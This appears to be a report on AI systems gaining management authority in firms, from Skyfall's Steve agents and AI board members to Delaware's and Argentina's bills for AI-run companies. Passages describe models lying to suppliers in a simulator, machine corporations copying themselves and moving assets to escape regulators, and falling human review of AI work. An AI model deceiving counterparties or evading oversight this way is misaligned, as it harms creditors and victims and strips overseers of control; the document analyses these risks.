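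By November Skyfall AI had bought three small digital businesses and put them under a network of agents called Steve. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that the first business's monthly revenue had risen by 127.7%. The second's was still about 3% below its level when Skyfall bought it. Steve had run the third for only a week.

The second result may be more impressive. Skyfall AI says the business had been shrinking for five years and had gone through a period with no new paying users, but is now stable and gaining customers. If so, holding revenue almost steady was an improvement on the trend.

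The first result may be less impressive than it sounds. Skyfall's announcement gives the growth as a multiple, without a dollar amount. A business that took in $2,000 a month would need only another $2,554 a month to grow by 127.7%, which a few dozen subscribers could supply. Revenue also leaves out the cost of advertising and of running the agents. Skyfall measured the growth "over the last quarter" but said that Steve had run the business for "over two months", so part of the growth may have come before Steve took over.

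There was also no control group. Skyfall chose which businesses to buy, presumably ones it thought it could improve. A new human owner with fresh money and a good mailing list might have done as well. Skyfall supplied all the figures, and the public dashboards it promised would hide the businesses' names, which makes it hard for outsiders to check the figures against other sources. The company plans to spend another $2 million on five more start-ups. Eight businesses would still be a small sample, but Skyfall could leave some of them under human managers for comparison.

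Steve makes forecasts using a model of the business, written as code, that links customers, product use, revenue and costs. For example, to choose between a cheap advertising campaign that would bring many visitors and a more expensive one aimed at likely buyers, it would estimate the sales from each, pick one, and later compare the forecast with the result. If the forecast was wrong, it changes the model. It can also rewrite its own instructions, and did so after testing several versions of its emails to customers.

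In one failure, an agent responsible for growth asked an engineering agent to publish a website update, and the engineering agent handed the job back. The two kept passing it to each other because neither took responsibility and one lacked the access it needed. Steve then changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent decides when others disagree. Human offices have the same problem and usually have a manager settle it, but a person would probably have got annoyed and asked someone after the second or third round.

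### What the owner still approves

Before Steve acts, a separate program checks the type of decision, the money involved and the effect on customers against a list of rules. The program can allow the action, allow it and notify the owner, hold it for approval, or block it. The human owner also sets Steve's goals. Skyfall calls Steve the first AI chief executive, but Steve needs permission for anything above a set limit, which makes its role closer to a branch manager's.

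Whether Steve's businesses count as AI-run firms depends on where the owner sets those limits. In Skyfall's own example, Steve may issue refunds of up to $30 by itself. It would need the owner's approval for a $31 refund, but could issue 200 refunds of $30, totaling $6,000, without asking unless the owner had also capped the total. Because the limits determine which choices reach a human, setting them well matters more than reviewing any single request.

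The list includes rules the system has learned over time as well as those the owner wrote. Skyfall AI says that improvements to the system must stay within the owner's limits. Even so, the owner sees each proposal with a forecast and confidence level that Steve itself produced, much like the uninformed board in Aghion and Tirole's model. An owner of one small web business can still check a forecast against the bank statement in an afternoon, but this would be harder with eight businesses and proposals arriving from all of them around the clock.

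## Large companies hand management work to AI, 2025 to 2026

An AI is more likely to gain real authority over something important inside a company that is already large than by running a small venture such as Claudius's fridge or Skyfall's three web businesses. Since 2024, several large organisations have announced roles for AI in their management. An AI may advise, carry out people's decisions, or make decisions itself, and its title is a poor guide to which of these it does. The AI systems with seats on boards have mostly given advice, while one software company has, with little publicity, let AI approve changes to its code.

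### An observer and a director

International Holding Company (IHC), the largest listed company in the United Arab Emirates, gave an AI system called Aiden Insight a place at its board meetings in February 2024. The technology firm G42 built the system with Microsoft, according to IHC (2024). The Abu Dhabi Media Office said that Aiden is an observer without a vote.

A second version of Aiden made strategic recommendations at the board meeting on results for the first quarter of 2025, according to Middle East AI News' *IHC confirms AI board observer as strategic cornerstone*. IHC's revenue rose 41% that quarter, to about $7.4 billion, but Aiden made those recommendations after the quarter had ended. In a press release carried by Zawya, IHC also credited Aiden with "executing strategic tasks", a phrase that could cover anything from drafting a summary to moving money.

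Kazakhstan went further in September 2025, when its government elected an AI system called SKAI to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the sovereign wealth fund it wholly owns. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) presented SKAI as an independent director with voting rights. The fund held $88.6 billion in assets at the end of 2025, and its companies employed about 257,000 people, according to Global SWF's *Fund of the Month (Apr'26)* (2026). Those companies include the national railway and the operator of the electricity grid.

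*AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025) quotes the rule in Kazakh company law that a director "may only be a natural person". Samruk-Kazyna replied to a shareholders' association that a special law lets the government choose the fund's directors. Ospanov, a lawyer in Kazakhstan, points out that this law covers who elects directors but not who is eligible.

He also asks who would sign SKAI's ballot when the board votes without meeting, as it did 16 of 21 times in 2025. Directors may not delegate their duties, but people have to upload SKAI's documents and arrange its part in each meeting. If those people work for the fund's managers, the managers control the information that reaches the director meant to supervise them.

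A court could in principle overturn a decision because of these problems, so Ospanov advises investors to ask for compensation in case one does. A challenge seems unlikely, though, because only a shareholder or certain directors can bring one, and the sole shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI.

Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* records that SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held after its election. Attendance does not show how SKAI voted or whether it changed an outcome. In the same document, the fund says its board uses AI to analyse data and prepare recommendations. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, a draft share-listing document for the national railway, calls SKAI an additional member "on a pilot basis" and confirms that the government can remove directors early. The prime minister chairs the board, and SKAI has at most one vote in eight.

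Fergana News asked whether the appointment was a publicity stunt. The board seat mostly was, like the earlier titles for VITAL and Tang Yu. Samruk-Kazyna's less conspicuous uses of AI may matter more. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool*, the fund reports using more than 35 AI agents in areas such as procurement, finance and investment. It plans to extend them to its companies and aims for AI to support up to 70% of decisions within two years.

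Support here means advice, and the target does not count how often people reject it. But the fund's head office has only 124 staff, about one for every 2,000 people in the group, and Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that superiors with so much to oversee will check little of it. The fund says that AI has cut the time engineers need to prepare a decision about injecting water into an oil field from 40 hours to two, and that the system added 12,000 tonnes of oil in 2025.

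If SKAI's advice came to determine how Kazakhstan ran its railway or grid, the state would depend on a system inside a company it owns. The government could still dismiss the board and switch SKAI off, with no private owner to refuse its orders. It might then lack the staff to do the system's work.

### Altman's successor

In October 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the economist Tyler Cowen it would be "shame on me" if another big company had an AI chief executive before OpenAI did (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025). When Cowen suggested that an AI might run the finance department, Altman said he meant the whole company. He called the idea a thought experiment that helped him design the organisation. He expected AI to do most of the work of running a sizeable division within a "small single-digit number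 of years".

Altman said in the same conversation that OpenAI itself was "very far" from having AI agents that could replace email and the messaging program Slack for its staff, because it had not tried to build them. He thought the models were nearly good enough.

Altman repeated the larger prediction in early 2026. He told *Forbes* that his succession plan was to hand OpenAI to an AI (Agarwal, 2026, *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI*). He also thought AI would soon do the job better than he could (Angelo, 2026, *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI*). By the summer he no longer thought people wanted this. He said they want to know who is responsible for a company's decisions and "don't really want an AI CEO" (The Next Web, *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO*).

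These statements are evidence of Altman's expectations and OpenAI's marketing, since none of them transferred a decision to an AI. Altman had also described to Cowen an arrangement that would satisfy people who want a human in charge, in which he would keep the public role while an AI worked out what to do. He would then have formal authority, but the AI could have most of the real authority without any announcement or change in the law. Mark Zuckerberg may be closer to trying something like this at Meta, where he is training an agent to do part of his job, according to Stuff (2026). The agent would be an assistant if it only gathered information for him, but it would have a larger role if he usually followed its recommendations.

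### Block cuts 4,000 jobs

Block, the American company behind the payment services Square and Cash App, has made the most ambitious attempt to hand managers' work to AI. On 26 February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs. In a letter to shareholders quoted by Payments Dive, he wrote that a much smaller team using the company's AI tools "can do more and do it better". Kurtenbach (2026) reported that Block's shares rose by more than 20% before the market opened the next day.

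AI was probably only part of the reason. Earlier that month, Block had been warning hundreds of employees that their jobs were at risk in an efficiency drive affecting up to 10% of staff (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026, *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push*). Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) notes that the company had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged. The share price jump reflects investors' expectations, and cutting payroll can please investors whether or not AI can do the work.

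Dorsey explained the plan a few weeks later in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, an essay he wrote with Roelof Botha, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia. They argue that middle managers exist mainly to pass information up and down a company. Since one person can effectively manage only three to eight others, a large company needs many layers of managers.

A company with 6,000 front-line staff and eight people under each manager would need 859 managers, including a chief executive and layers of two, 12, 94 and 750 below. If AI let each manager handle 50 people, the company would need only 124. Coase argued that the rising cost of management limits the size of firms, and Block hopes to remove much of that cost.

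Block's staff work remotely, so most of their discussions, plans and code already exist as records. Dorsey and Botha want AI to turn these into a constantly updated "world model" of the company, which employees could use to see what others are building, what is stuck and where resources are going. AI would build a second model, of Block's customers, from their transactions.

Under the plan, Block would have no permanent middle management and only three kinds of job. Specialists build and run the systems. "Directly responsible individuals" take charge of a problem, such as merchants leaving Square, for perhaps 90 days, and can draw staff and resources from several teams. "Player-coaches" train colleagues while doing technical work themselves.

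People would keep the final say on ethical questions, new situations and decisions that could threaten the company's existence. But somebody has to notice that a situation is new. If employees learn about the business mainly from the AI's model, they may never hear about a problem that the model has classified as routine. Even an employee with full formal authority over a problem for 90 days could depend on the system for what she knows about it.

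The AI would also deal with customers directly. In Dorsey and Botha's example, it predicts that a restaurant will soon run short of cash, puts together a short-term loan, adjusts the repayments and offers the loan before the owner asks. No product manager decides to create that loan. People would still build the lending system, and the owner could refuse the offer, but the AI would choose which businesses received offers and when. Giving AI these decisions delegates more than having it move reports between offices. The arrangement would resemble private rule only if restaurants could not get payment services or credit elsewhere.

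Dorsey and Botha concede that Block is in the "early stages" and that parts of the plan will probably break. People made the biggest decision so far, which was to cut jobs. Dorsey, who is both chief executive and chair, can change course if the system fails, though he would have to rehire people to restore the old structure. Botha sits on Block's board, according to Sequoia's *Jack Dorsey*, so one of the directors responsible for supervising Dorsey helped him write the plan.

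### Twice as many changes, fewer human reviewers

Software companies offer better evidence of what happens when AI takes over work on a large scale, because they record almost every step. A programmer who wants to change a company's code usually submits a pull request, which a colleague reviews before the change becomes part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double completed pull requests per engineer within a year. Each month's active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as written by AI.

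He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers whose AI use had not changed. They attribute a 1.5-fold to 2.09-fold increase in output to AI. The range is wide because output rose for everyone in early 2026, and they could not tell how much of that shared rise was due to AI. Developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median code change grew from 35 lines to 61.

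Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with at least one human reviewer fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Applying these percentages to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle.

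| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| At least one human reviewer | 89 | 211 |
| Written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| No human reviewer | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. By the end of the study, AI reviewers examined 84% of pull requests, up from about 19%. Late in the study, the company also began letting software approve some changes automatically. AI was then writing the code, advising on it and, for some changes, making the final decision. People had allowed this and could withdraw permission.

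The company did not have to undo a larger share of changes. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that the missing reviews were unnecessary, because the study did not measure security flaws, service failures or how hard the code would be to maintain. Code changes are also unusually easy to reverse, since a team can often restore the previous version. A company may find it much harder to undo an AI's decision to dismiss an employee or cancel a supplier's contract.

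### From 180% more code changes to 30% more releases

Writing more code does not necessarily give customers more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier and measured the effect at each stage of production, including commits (saved sets of changes) and releases (finished versions for users).

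| Stage | Output after adopting all three generations of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Commits | 2.8 times (+180%) |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times (+50%) |
| Releases | 1.3 times (+30%) |

Demirer and colleagues say the effect shrinks because people still have to do some of the work at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one cannot easily replace the other.

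In a simplified version of their model, AI's output *A* and human effort *H* have equal weight and both start at 1. An elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of 1 − 1/0.25 = −3, so final output is (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³) raised to the power −⅓. If *A* doubles and *H* stays the same, output rises by 21%. If *A* grows tenfold, output rises by about 26%, which is roughly the limit however large *A* becomes. Output can pass that limit only if human effort increases or the process changes to need less of it.

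Demirer and colleagues also studied four large app marketplaces. More new apps appeared, but total use of apps in their first three months did not increase. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them. So besides writing code, somebody still had to decide what was worth building and persuade customers to use it. The fifteen start-ups with twelve sales had the same difficulty.

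These results suggest that a company cannot multiply its output just by handing production to AI, but they do not show that people will keep the remaining decisions. When reviewers are the bottleneck, a company can hire more of them, accept the delay or let AI approve the work. The company that He and colleagues studied had more people reviewing but relied mainly on automated review. Demirer and colleagues studied mostly public code, so they could not say whether other companies were doing the same with internal software.

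### AI that builds AI

The leading AI laboratories have handed the most work to AI. Their models write most of their code and do a growing share of their research. People still decide which models to train and when to release them, but they increasingly base those decisions on code and experiments that AI produced.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses code review to estimate how much attention people pay to such work. It covers public code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI. The true share was probably higher, because AI-written code often leaves no trace.

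About 80% of the pull requests without such traces had a human reviewer other than the author. The rate for those with traces was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very active people caused it. Among "fleet operators", the group with the clearest signs of heavy automation, the rate fell below 30%. It had been only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI seems to have widened an existing difference between these developers and most others.

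The laboratories keep their most important code private and may check it more strictly than public code, so outsiders cannot tell from public projects how often a laboratory's researchers reject an AI's experiment or rewrite its code. If reviewers miss a training mistake, it could reach every company whose agents run on that laboratory's models.

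## Lawmakers consider companies managed by AI, 2025 to 2026

Block and the AI laboratories handed decisions to AI without needing a change in company law, because people still held the legally required posts. In 2026, officials in Delaware and Argentina proposed letting software openly manage companies. Delaware's plan was still a draft in mid-November, and Argentina's was still a bill in late September.

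### One owner and an AI manager

The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2 June 2026) would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. It would also set up a sandbox, a supervised trial under relaxed rules. A state committee had studied the idea for a year, according to Spotlight Delaware. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" in April when the investor Mark Cuban wrote online that some state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent.

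Every AIC has exactly one owner, called its member, which appoints an AI agent as manager. This reverses the natural-person requirement. If the agent stops working, the member must run the company itself and appoint another agent within 30 days. A court can dissolve an AIC that has had no AI agent for 30 days.

A business would get into the sandbox in four steps:

1. An existing Delaware company applies. It describes the proposed business and its risks, lists the state laws it wants waived, and explains how it would shut the trial down.
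2. The Secretary of State's office reviews the application within ten business days and consults the agencies concerned.
3. A committee decides, normally within 30 days of the application. Its ten voting members include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, and approval takes six votes.
4. The applicant forms the AIC, becomes its member, and has up to 24 months to finish the trial.

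The agent must record every action it takes, and officials can audit the records on request. The applicant must also swear that it can terminate the agent, though the draft does not require anyone to test this.

An AIC that loses its member must dissolve, which rules out the memberless company that Bayern designed. An AIC also may not own another AIC. But the member can be an LLC, and the draft does not stop an AIC from owning an LLC that owns a second AIC. The committee would have to notice such a chain and refuse the application.

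Read literally, the draft would bar AICs from serving individuals during the trial. An AIC could offer its service only to a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. A shop like Andon Market, for example, could not serve walk-in customers.

Banking is the only line of business the draft rules out altogether. *Spotlight Delaware* asked the principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant. He chuckled, said "fair enough", and added that he did not think a company would do that in the real world. The draft leaves decisions about vital infrastructure to the committee, which could turn down such an application.

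### Who pays for the agent's mistakes

Zeberkiewicz said that companies would join the sandbox for its liability shield. The member does not owe the AIC's debts merely because it owns the AIC, and is not responsible for the agent's acts as long as the AIC had adequate capital at the time. The member loses this protection if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or if it let the AIC do business outside its stated purpose when it knew or should have known that this was happening.

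To have adequate capital, an AIC must be able to pay its debts as they fall due. Its assets must also exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash. The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure.

Suppose the minimum is $100,000. An AIC has $300,000 in assets, including $120,000 in cash, and owes $150,000. It passes because its assets exceed $250,000, the sum of its debts and the minimum. Its agent then causes an accident, and a court awards the victim $1 million. The AIC now owes $1.15 million and has $300,000 in assets. If all the creditors share equally in proportion to what they are owed, the victim gets about $261,000.

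Another provision might give the victim far more. The member must add capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and the AIC's creditors can enforce that duty. After the award, the AIC would need more than $1.25 million in assets, so the member would have to put in over $950,000, enough to pay the victim in full. That reading would remove much of the member's liability shield. A court would have to decide which provision prevails, and even if this one did, the victim could collect only what the member had.

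The draft is stricter about what the agent knew and intended. A court would presume that the AIC knows any fact its agent holds or can derive from its training, which is a great deal for a large language model. It would also presume that the agent intended any consequence a prudent person would have foreseen. A supplier deceived by an invented price, like those in Andon Labs' simulator, would therefore not have to find where the agent's records show it deciding to lie. The presumptions apply to the agent and the AIC, but not to the member.

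### Waived laws and confidential files

An applicant can ask for exemption from any Delaware statute, regulation or licence. The agency that administers a rule can refuse to waive it, and criminal law, consumer protection and claims for damages still apply. Two members of the committee that studied the plan, including its chair, Patrick Callahan, told *Spotlight Delaware* that they could not foresee which exemptions companies would want.

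The public would learn little about the trials because, as Quinn noted, the draft exempts many records from Delaware's freedom-of-information law. The exemption covers the applications, the companies' reports to the state and the results of investigations, although officials could share these with other regulators, auditors and grand juries.

The committee would have to publish a final report, but lawmakers might have to decide whether to extend the law before they could read it. The sandbox would start up to six months after the law's enactment and run for 30 months, and the law would expire 36 months after enactment. The report would be due within six months of the end of the last trial, so it could be due after the law expires. The committee could publish interim reports, but would not have to.

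Delaware would have unusually strong power to stop an AIC. The Secretary of State, or an official she names, could immediately suspend a participant and order its AIC dissolved. The grounds include anything "harmful to the interests of this State or its residents". The company could appeal only to the committee, which the Secretary chairs, and the draft rules out any further appeal. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court either. The state could therefore act quickly, but a company would have little protection against a bad decision.

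The same Secretary, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has a reason to want AICs to succeed. Fees and taxes on companies bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. She told a meeting in June that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". LoPucki had warned that competition for this money would lead states to avoid restricting such companies. The trial would raise little. Each AIC pays $1,000 a year, so even 2,000 of them would add about 0.1% to what Delaware already collects from companies. AICs would raise substantial revenue only if they became a permanent and popular kind of company.

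Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to move them into ordinary state law if the trial goes well. Many of the safeguards are in the draft's sandbox chapter, so they would lapse with it unless lawmakers wrote them into the permanent law.

| Safeguard | Where it stands in the draft |
|---|---|
| A committee decides who may form an AIC | Sandbox chapter |
| Officials can audit records on request | Sandbox chapter |
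| The owner must be able to terminate the agent | Sandbox chapter |
| Customers learn who owns the AIC and how to complain | Sandbox chapter |
| The AIC must have adequate capital | Company chapter |
| The agent must record its actions | Company chapter |
| A court can dissolve the AIC for cause | Company chapter |

*AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the draft has cleared a legislative subcommittee. But nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly by 19 November, according to Quinn. State Representative Cyndie Romer, who sits on the subcommittee for the sandbox, expects lawmakers to consider it in 2027. The draft will need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax.

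### Argentina's "non-human corporations"

In late May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 company law. Milei presented part of it as a law for "non-human corporations". The draft, the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), provides for two kinds of company that fit that description.

The first is the "automated company", a company of any type whose business is carried out by AI agents or other autonomous software and whose ordinary operations need no human staff. It would have to put "Automatizada" in its name, and it would pay out of its own assets for any harm its software caused.

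The second is a company form of the DAO, an organisation that runs on rules written in code. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* that this form still needs a human legal representative to sign whatever requires a person's signature. It also needs a promoter, who sets the company up and has unlimited liability.

That liability is narrow. Suppose a promoter orders $20,000 of legal and programming work to create a DAO. If the company is never registered, she owes the whole sum. Once it is registered, the company takes over the debt and she no longer owes it. If the DAO's software causes $5 million of damage a year later, this provision does not make her pay any of it.

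The legal representative is liable only for deliberate wrongdoing, for abusing the position, or for breaking the law, the company's rules or its instructions. Someone who lawfully signs what the software proposes would probably not be liable. Argentine authorities would therefore have a person with formal authority to deal with, but that person might have no real authority over the company.

The draft would help officials trace a DAO's owners, because only people who have proved their identity could hold a share in it. Inspectors would need a court order to see any part of the DAO's code that is a trade secret. Registries would have 24 hours to register a simplified joint-stock company whose papers were in order, and such a company could be automated. *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval, adds that a single-owner company could own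 other single-owner companies.

The deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, told senators on 24 June that there was no reason to think automated companies would be less safe (Ybarra, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, 2026). Critics at the hearing raised concerns about liability, money laundering, jobs and the loss of state control (Muñoz, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, 2026). The bill then stalled until the government revived it in committee on 11 August (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). Later that month, the government decided to amend it, mainly the rules on automated companies, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026). The details of the May draft may therefore change.

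Argentine experts disagree about how much the bill would change. Some told the news agency EFE that it was a leap into the void that would make the country a "laboratory of artificial impunity" (ABC Color, *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*, 2026). Daniel Vítolo, a former head of the country's company regulator, said the media had overstated what the bill contains. He favours giving AI legal personality so that it can be regulated (Perfil, *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia*, 2026). A rival bill in the lower house, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would also allow automated companies, though its title includes "human responsibility".

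### The case for a legal form

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents can already trade by themselves and that a ban would fail. They say a legal form would give people who deal with an agent somebody to sue, with a registered address and some money. They warn that without a careful American version, the business will go offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. Nay's company leads the partnership that is developing the plan with the state, so both have a stake in it.

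The Marshall Islands already permits DAOs, according to Markovic, so companies have an offshore alternative. But registration in Delaware would be voluntary, so an honest company might accept audits in return for the liability shield, while a fraudster would be unlikely to apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General.

It is sometimes easy to find a responsible party under current law. Callahan told the June meeting that Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to its trading platforms, and that nobody was clearly accountable when agents made mistakes. But if a bank's own agent makes a bad trade, the customer can normally sue the bank. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay for wrong advice from its chatbot and refused to treat the chatbot as responsible for its own actions. The case for a new legal form is stronger when an agent has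 no known operator, but such agents are also the least likely to register.

The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein developed the A-corp, a company that AIs run and humans own, to address this problem. They observe that an AI has no body and can copy itself, split or merge with others, so a victim may not be able to tell which AI caused the harm. They distinguish "thin" identification, which connects each action to a human who can be held accountable, from "thick" identification, which sorts the copies into lasting units that the law can treat as single actors.

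For example, if 500 copies of an agent placed orders for the same A-corp, a cheated supplier would not need to know which copy placed its order, because the A-corp would owe the money and its human owner would be on record. This would work against agents trying to conceal their activities only if banks and suppliers refused to deal with any agent that had no registered company behind it.

### Companies that copy themselves

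In December 2026, Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a paper against such companies, which they call machine corporations, or M-corps. Markovic describes the paper's main scenario, in which thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group files court challenges, moves money to sister companies and creates new companies to hold it.

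LoPucki had made a similar argument about copies in 2018. Argentina's 24-hour registration could make Hoel and Aguirre's scenario easier to carry out, while a Delaware AIC would have to wait for the committee. Delaware would also let only the member, not the agent, sue in the AIC's name, which would slow a flood of court challenges.

Their point about deterrence applies even to a single company. A business that breaks the law risks a fine or dissolution, and if people run it, they also risk prison. Suppose, with invented figures, that an illegal scheme would earn a company $10 million, with a 20% chance of getting caught and a $30 million fine. A human manager would get a $500,000 bonus for the scheme. Half of the managers who get caught go to prison, and this one would pay $10 million to avoid prison.

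| | Company with no human manager | Manager of a human-run company |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the scheme | $10 million | $500,000 |
| Expected penalty | 20% × $30 million = $6 million | 10% × $10 million = $1 million |
| Expected result | Gain of $4 million | Loss of $500,000 |

An M-corp that cared only about profit would go ahead with the scheme, but the human manager would refuse, even though it would be just as profitable for her company.

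If the chance of detection were 20%, a government would need a fine of more than $50 million to deter the M-corp. But a company cannot pay more than it has. If the M-corp had moved its money so that the government could collect only $15 million, the expected penalty could not exceed $3 million. If only $8 million were left, no fine would deter it even if detection were certain, because it would keep at least $2 million of the profit. Moving assets therefore weakens deterrence more than the lack of a person to jail does. Delaware's capital rules address this problem, provided the minimum is high enough.

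The human manager's answer also depends on how often executives who get caught go to prison. If only one in ten did, her expected penalty would be $200,000, and she would take the bonus. The owners could also raise the bonus above $1 million and still expect to gain. That would carry other risks, since a manager paid to break the law can later confess.

Not every AI would make the M-corp's calculation. Park found that models often kept to their developer's training under pressure from shareholders. As far as Andon Labs could tell, the model that earned the most in its simulator never lied to a supplier. But other models lied when told that only their bank balance counted, and an owner could choose a model because it lacks scruples.

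The historian Yuval Noah Harari has a different fear, that an AI company facing bankruptcy would do anything to avoid it, because bankruptcy would be its death (The Irish Times, *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought*, 2026). This assumes that the AI aims to keep the company in business. In CEO-Bench, two leading models let their businesses lose every customer and still held cash at the end. An agent like that might not try to avoid bankruptcy, but it could still leave creditors and customers with nothing.

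Hoel and Aguirre add that prosecutors would struggle to prove intent, because the evidence could lie in millions or billions of documents recording the AI's reasoning. But prosecutors could use AI to search those documents, and human executives leave no such record of their thoughts. Intent would be much harder to prove if developers trained models to reason in a form that people cannot read, a practice Hoel and Aguirre want governments to ban. Delaware's presumption of intent would help in some cases, though it is unclear whether a criminal court would accept it.

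### An accountable human or an off-switch

Hoel and Aguirre mainly propose that every company should have at least one identifiable person with real control over it and responsibility for what it does. This would apply to companies that operate in a country as well as those registered there. They also propose a national register that links each AI agent to a human supervisor, and using international anti-money-laundering rules to cut M-corps off from banks.

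Hoel and Aguirre admit that they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. In the example above, an M-corp that expected to gain $4 million could offer a stranger $1 million to accept a 10% risk of prison. Someone poor or badly informed might take much less. The requirement of real control is meant to exclude such people, but a regulator would have to check that the person has it. Aghion and Tirole's test would help, since a supervisor who has never reversed one of the AI's decisions may not be in control. Hoel and Aguirre also leave open how far one country can restrict companies formed in another.

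*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) gives a reason to worry less about AI-run companies, since governments create companies and can dissolve them. A government could not shut down an AI with the rights of a human being in the same way. This is a good argument for giving legal rights to the company and not to the AI itself.

Dissolving a company does not stop its software. Dissolution ends the company's right to make new contracts and leads to the sale of its assets, but a copy of the agent could keep running under a sister company the same day. Fully stopping an AI-run company would require both the power to dissolve it and a way to shut down the agent. Delaware's sandbox requires both, at least on paper, while Argentina's May draft relied mainly on the register and human representatives.

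### Rules already in force

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. For example, if a delivery firm's AI agent sends a lorry down a closed road and someone is hurt, the firm cannot argue in its defence that the agent acted on its own.

The victim must still prove the rest of the case, including that the firm was negligent, and the firm can still argue that something else caused the accident. AB 316 also does not ensure that the firm can pay damages. If the delivery firm were an M-corp with $20,000 in the bank, the victim could win and collect almost nothing. She could also sue the AI model's developer, which would probably have the money, but she would need to show that the developer was at fault. The law does not settle whether an owner who only invested in the M-corp has "used"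 its AI.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that no AI is a legal person yet, but Markovic reports that at least four American states have banned AI personhood. These bans could stop an AI from owning property or suing in its own name. They would do little about an M-corp, where the company is the legal person and the AI only runs it. To close that gap, a state would have to regulate who may manage a company, not just who may be a legal person. It would then face LoPucki's problem, since those rules normally come from the place where the company is registered.

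## Whether a dominant AI-run firm could come to govern

Company law restrains an AI-run firm only while a government can enforce it. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) points out, in a discussion of superintelligent AI, that licensing, liability and sanctions all depend on the state's ability to compel obedience. No AI-run firm is yet important enough to put that ability in doubt. The arguments made since 2025 are about hypothetical firms, and they begin with whether such a firm would outgrow companies run by people.

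### Thirty thousand copies of one manager

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* that a dominant AI-run firm would come to govern. He assumes AI that can do practically anything a person can. He is only 25% sure that his essay roughly describes how firms staffed by such AI would work.

Patel's main example is Google. It can hire and train good people only slowly, but it could copy an AI engineer, or a whole team that had worked well together, as often as it could pay for the computers. Copying would change management even more. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees, so he relies on reports and dashboards. Patel imagines copies of an "AI Sundar" replacing all 30,000 middle managers, reviewing every code change and handling every negotiation.

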